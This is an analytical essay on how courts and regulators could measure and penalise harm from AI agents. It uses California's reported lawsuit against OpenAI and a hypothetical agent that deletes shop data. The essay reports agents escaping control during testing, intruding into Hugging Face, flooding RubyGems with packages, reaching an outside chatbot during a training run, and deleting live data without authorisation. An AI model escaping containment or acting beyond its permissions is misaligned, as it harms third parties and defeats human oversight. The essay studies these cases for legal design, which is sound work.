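On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other incidents. According to the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though losing control of an agent does not always mean that it attacked someone. *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the state counts only 27 incidents that the company had made public.

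California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it tested its models. It also claims that the testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments.

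OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on any of the allegations.

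IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the remedies the state wants. They differ in how much they depend on a counterfactual:

| Remedy | What the state has to show | Does it need a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalties | OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, and how many times | No |
| Injunction | The wrongdoing is likely to continue or happen again | Only about the future |
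| Nuisance abatement | OpenAI's conduct helped create a hazard that still exists | Partly |
| Restitution | OpenAI acquired money or property through the unfair practice | Yes |
| Disgorgement | OpenAI profited from the unfair practice | Yes |

The penalty applies to anyone who "engages, has engaged, or proposes to engage in unfair competition" (Counsel Stack, *California Statutes*, 2026), so a company can owe it before it has harmed anyone. The maximum is $2,500 per violation. In setting the amount, a court considers circumstances including the seriousness of the misconduct, how long it lasted, whether it was willful and how much money the defendant has (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Unfair competition and false advertising*, 2023).

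Harm can still affect the size of the penalty, because it bears on how serious the violation was. According to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI's agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of code, and that RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May. OpenAI might argue that other spam would have forced the suspension anyway. Even if true, that would only be a reason for a smaller penalty.

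How the court counts violations matters more. If it treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI companies, the maximum would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion the same way, the maximum would be about $88 million. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. The same communication could count twice, once under the Unfair Competition Law and once under the state's False Advertising Law. The state did not have to prove that any patient or doctor would have chosen differently without the misleading marketing.

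### Orders about the future and claims to past profits

Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. To decide whether to grant such an injunction, the court has to predict what OpenAI would do without it. OpenAI can respond that it is already making these changes. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that, after the intrusion, the company promised more isolated test environments and faster intervention when agents misbehave.

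The state points to an incident on 20 September, after those improvements had begun. IBTimes UK reports the allegation that an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers stepped in. If true, this is good evidence that the problem could recur. The parties can also test such a prediction, for instance by staging 100 escapes and counting how many the new system stops within a minute. Nobody can run a comparable test on what A's employee would have done on one past afternoon.

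Abatement means removing a hazard, and what happened in the past matters more for this remedy. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court made three companies pay to address lead paint in old houses because they had promoted it while knowing its dangers. But the court limited the order to houses built before 1951, since the evidence did not show that the companies' promotions had led anyone to use lead paint in later ones. If the hazard in OpenAI's case is its current testing, the link between the company and the hazard is much easier to prove. If the state also wanted OpenAI to pay for cleaning up code libraries, it would have to show which problems in them OpenAI's agents had caused.

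Restitution returns money or property that the defendant acquired through the unfair practice. RubyGems' administrators may have lost days of work removing packages, but OpenAI did not gain that time, so restitution would probably not cover it. Customers who say they paid for ChatGPT because of misleading safety statements have a better claim. The court would have to decide whether they would have subscribed anyway, or what a subscription was worth to someone who knew the truth.

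Disgorgement makes a company give up its profits from wrongdoing, even profits that did not come from the victims. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsored the 2023 bill that allows it in cases like this one. The resulting statute, *Government Code section 12527.6* (Public.Law), requires courts to take account of any penalties and restitution they have already ordered.

The profit depends on the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that secure testing would have cost OpenAI $30 million and delayed a new model by four weeks, each worth $5 million in profit. OpenAI then gained $50 million compared with testing securely, or everything the model has earned compared with never developing it. The first comparison fits the complaint better, because the state objects to how OpenAI tested its models, not to their existence.

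Unlike the attorney general, a private claimant under the same law must have lost money or property as a result of the unfair competition, even if it wants only an injunction. Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and two SpaceX companies on 12 November, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). If a nonprofit relies on money it spent responding to the companies' conduct, it may have to show that it would not have spent the money anyway.

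### A baseline written into the rule

American law on oil spills shows how a regulator can choose the baseline in advance. After a spill, public officials called trustees can claim the cost of restoring natural resources, and compensation for the loss of those resources until they recover. The regulations under the Oil Pollution Act define the baseline as the condition of the resources and their services "that would have existed had the incident not occurred".

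This is the but-for test with the comparison fixed in advance. Trustees assume the spill did not happen and leave everything else unchanged, such as older pollution or a bad winter. They do not compare the river with an unspoiled one or ask what a careful captain would have done. The regulations also specify what evidence trustees may use, including records from before the spill, data from similar unaffected places, and direct counts of changes such as dead animals.

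Suppose a stretch of river has 300 trout per kilometre after a spill, while an unaffected stretch upstream has 500. In earlier years, the lower stretch had 90 percent as many trout as the upper one. The baseline is therefore 450 trout per kilometre, and the spill reduced the population by 150 trout per kilometre. If trustees follow the regulations, a court presumes that their assessment is correct, and the polluter has to rebut it.

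A rule for AI agents could settle the disputes that these regulations leave to the evidence. It might define a shop's expected sales as its average over the previous eight weeks, adjusted by a published index of online sales. If B averaged 100 orders a day and the index fell by 10 percent, the baseline would be 90 orders a day. If the rule also deducted days when an unrelated outage would have closed the shop, B's loss would be 2 days × 90 orders a day × 50 euros per order = 9,000 euros.

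The rule could require courts to ignore any planned human action that nobody had begun, such as the one in the ticket. B would then recover the 9,000 euros without anyone having to guess what the employee would have done. A would sometimes pay for data that was about to disappear anyway, but a legislature might accept that because A can easily prevent the problem by requiring approval for deletions. A legislature has much less reason to make courts ignore the outage, which A could not have prevented.

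### Comparing before anyone is harmed

A regulator can also require a firm that is introducing an agent to collect evidence of what would have happened without it. The firm randomly chooses which cases the agent handles, so it doesn't have to search for comparable cases after an accident.

Suppose A stores data for 2,000 shops and gives the agent to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, for three months. In that time, 30 shops with the agent and 10 without it lose data. The difference is 20 losses per 1,000 shops, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 8 to 32. Because A chose the shops at random, it cannot easily explain the difference by saying that the agent got the messiest accounts. The trial is good evidence that the agent, as A used it, made data loss more common overall.

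It is weaker evidence about B, even if B was one of the 30. By Tian and Pearl's formula, the probability that a typical shop among the 30 would have kept its data without the agent is at least two thirds. Allowing for chance, that lower bound could be as low as about 32 percent. B was also not typical, because its volume had an open deletion ticket.

Suppose 10 shops in each group had such a ticket, and 8 lost data with the agent and 7 without it. For these shops, the probability is between 12.5 and 37.5 percent, so B would lose. But 10 shops per group is a very small sample. The group without the agent at least shows how A's employees handle these tickets when no agent gets there first, which a replay cannot do. They destroyed the data in 7 of 10 cases, though the true rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. A regulator that foresaw this dispute could have A draw lots separately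 among shops with open tickets until enough shops were included.

Rare harms need larger trials. If 3 in 1,000 shops lost data with the agent and 1 in 1,000 without it, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 6 losses per 1,000, so the agent might even reduce losses. With 10,000 shops in each group and the same rates, the interval would run from about 0.8 to 3.2.

In a staged release, every shop eventually gets the agent, but a random draw decides when. Shops that are still waiting serve as the comparison group. If A started with its most willing customers instead, their later losses might reflect the kind of customers they are rather than the agent's effect. A staged release is easier for customers to accept than permanently leaving some of them out, but the comparison ends when the last shop gets the agent, so it can miss harm that takes longer to appear.

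In a trial mode, the software logs the actions the agent proposes without carrying them out. A's employees work as usual and do not see the proposals. Suppose the agent proposes to delete live data at 25 of 1,000 shops. The employees lose data at 10 shops, and 4 of those are among the 25, an overlap that a randomised trial cannot measure. If A had let the agent act, the agent would have deleted the data of 21 shops that in fact kept it, or 84 percent of the 25.

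The 84 percent figure assumes that every proposed deletion would have succeeded and that the employees would not have stepped in. Trial mode also becomes less realistic after the first proposal. The agent may notice that the volume still exists and try again, or do something it would not have done if the first deletion had worked. Trial mode is therefore better at measuring an agent's first harmful action than at predicting what the agent would do over a long run.

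A fair objection to leaving some shops without the agent is that they lose its benefits. If the agent saves each shop 50 euros a month, the 1,000 shops without it give up 150,000 euros over three months. They also avoid 20 losses, worth 180,000 euros if each costs 9,000, so they end up 30,000 euros ahead. If the agent saves each shop 100 euros a month, they end up 120,000 euros behind. The regulator may not know which is true until the trial ends, so it should set a rule in advance for stopping early if either group is doing much worse.

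A can avoid the objection by giving every shop the agent and randomly choosing which deletions need human approval. This design also suits a negligence claim better, because it measures the effect of an approval step.

### Who chooses the baseline

If A designs the comparison, it can make almost any agent look safe. It could compare the 30 losses with those of a careless contractor who lost data at 50 shops in 1,000. It could stop the trial when the results look good, or decide afterwards not to count data restored within two days as lost. The dispute over Waymo's modelled human driver shows that even a sensible company may choose a baseline that others find too generous.

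The regulator should write down the baseline, the definition of a loss and the end date before the randomized trial starts. Someone outside the firm should make the random assignments, and the firm should have to publish every result. A court could then presume that the result is correct, as it does for an oil-spill assessment that follows the regulations, and let either side show that the case before it is different.

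If regulators write the baseline into a rule, firms will still contest it by lobbying over the rule, and the baseline can become outdated. Suppose a rule assumes that human staff lose data at 10 shops in 1,000, but better backups have since cut that to 2. An agent that loses data at 9 in 1,000 would pass as an improvement, although it now causes more than four times as many losses as the staff it replaces. Re-measuring the baseline regularly helps, provided that some firms still do the work without agents.

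### A fixed charge for each unauthorised effect

A legislature can avoid the comparison by setting a price for each unauthorised effect, such as every live volume an agent deletes without permission. The regulator still has to prove that the agent did it and that nobody had authorised it, but not what would have happened otherwise. Washington State does something similar for oil spills, charging compensation of $1 to $300 per gallon, depending on the spill's size, the type of oil and how sensitive the place is.

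Private claimants can sometimes use fixed amounts too. Under *Business and Professions Code section 6153* (Public.Law), people who sue over the illegal recruitment of clients for lawyers can claim either between $5,000 and $100,000 per violation or three times their actual damages. A claimant who cannot prove actual damages can claim the per-violation amount.

To deter the right amount of harm, the charge for an unauthorised deletion should roughly match the average harm such a deletion causes. If a deletion has a 40 percent chance of causing a loss of 9,000 euros that would not otherwise have happened, the average harm is 3,600 euros. If only half of these deletions are detected, the charge should double to 7,200 euros. Someone still has to estimate the 40 percent, but one planned comparison could provide an estimate for thousands of cases.

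An average charge is too high or too low in nearly every case. A charge of 7,200 euros might lead A to pay people to check thousands of nearly worthless volumes, while a hospital's supplier could treat it as a minor expense. The legislature could set different rates according to how much data the agent deleted, what kind it was and how quickly it was restored. These are all facts about what happened, though each extra category adds something the parties can dispute.

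The penalty amounts in existing laws have little to do with any such calculation. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's separate lawsuit over ChatGPT seeks up to $10,000 per violation. That is four times California's maximum. KQED reported that businesses that defrauded consumers in California sometimes paid only a couple of thousand dollars in civil penalties before the state added disgorgement. Disgorgement fixed that weakness, but it brings back the question of what would have happened otherwise.

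A charge per effect also gives firms a reason to hide effects. California already accuses OpenAI of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. A much higher charge for unreported effects would help only if the regulator has an independent way to find them, such as reports from the people affected or logs held by another company.

If the money goes to the state, B is no better off. Legislators could instead have the charge paid to the victim and deducted from any damages the victim later wins. B could also have negotiated a fixed sum in its contract, for example 3,000 euros for each day its shop is closed after an unauthorised deletion, even if something else would have closed it anyway. English courts generally enforce such a clause unless the sum is out of all proportion to the customer's legitimate interest. After three days of closure, A would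 owe 9,000 euros, and neither the ticket nor the outage would matter.
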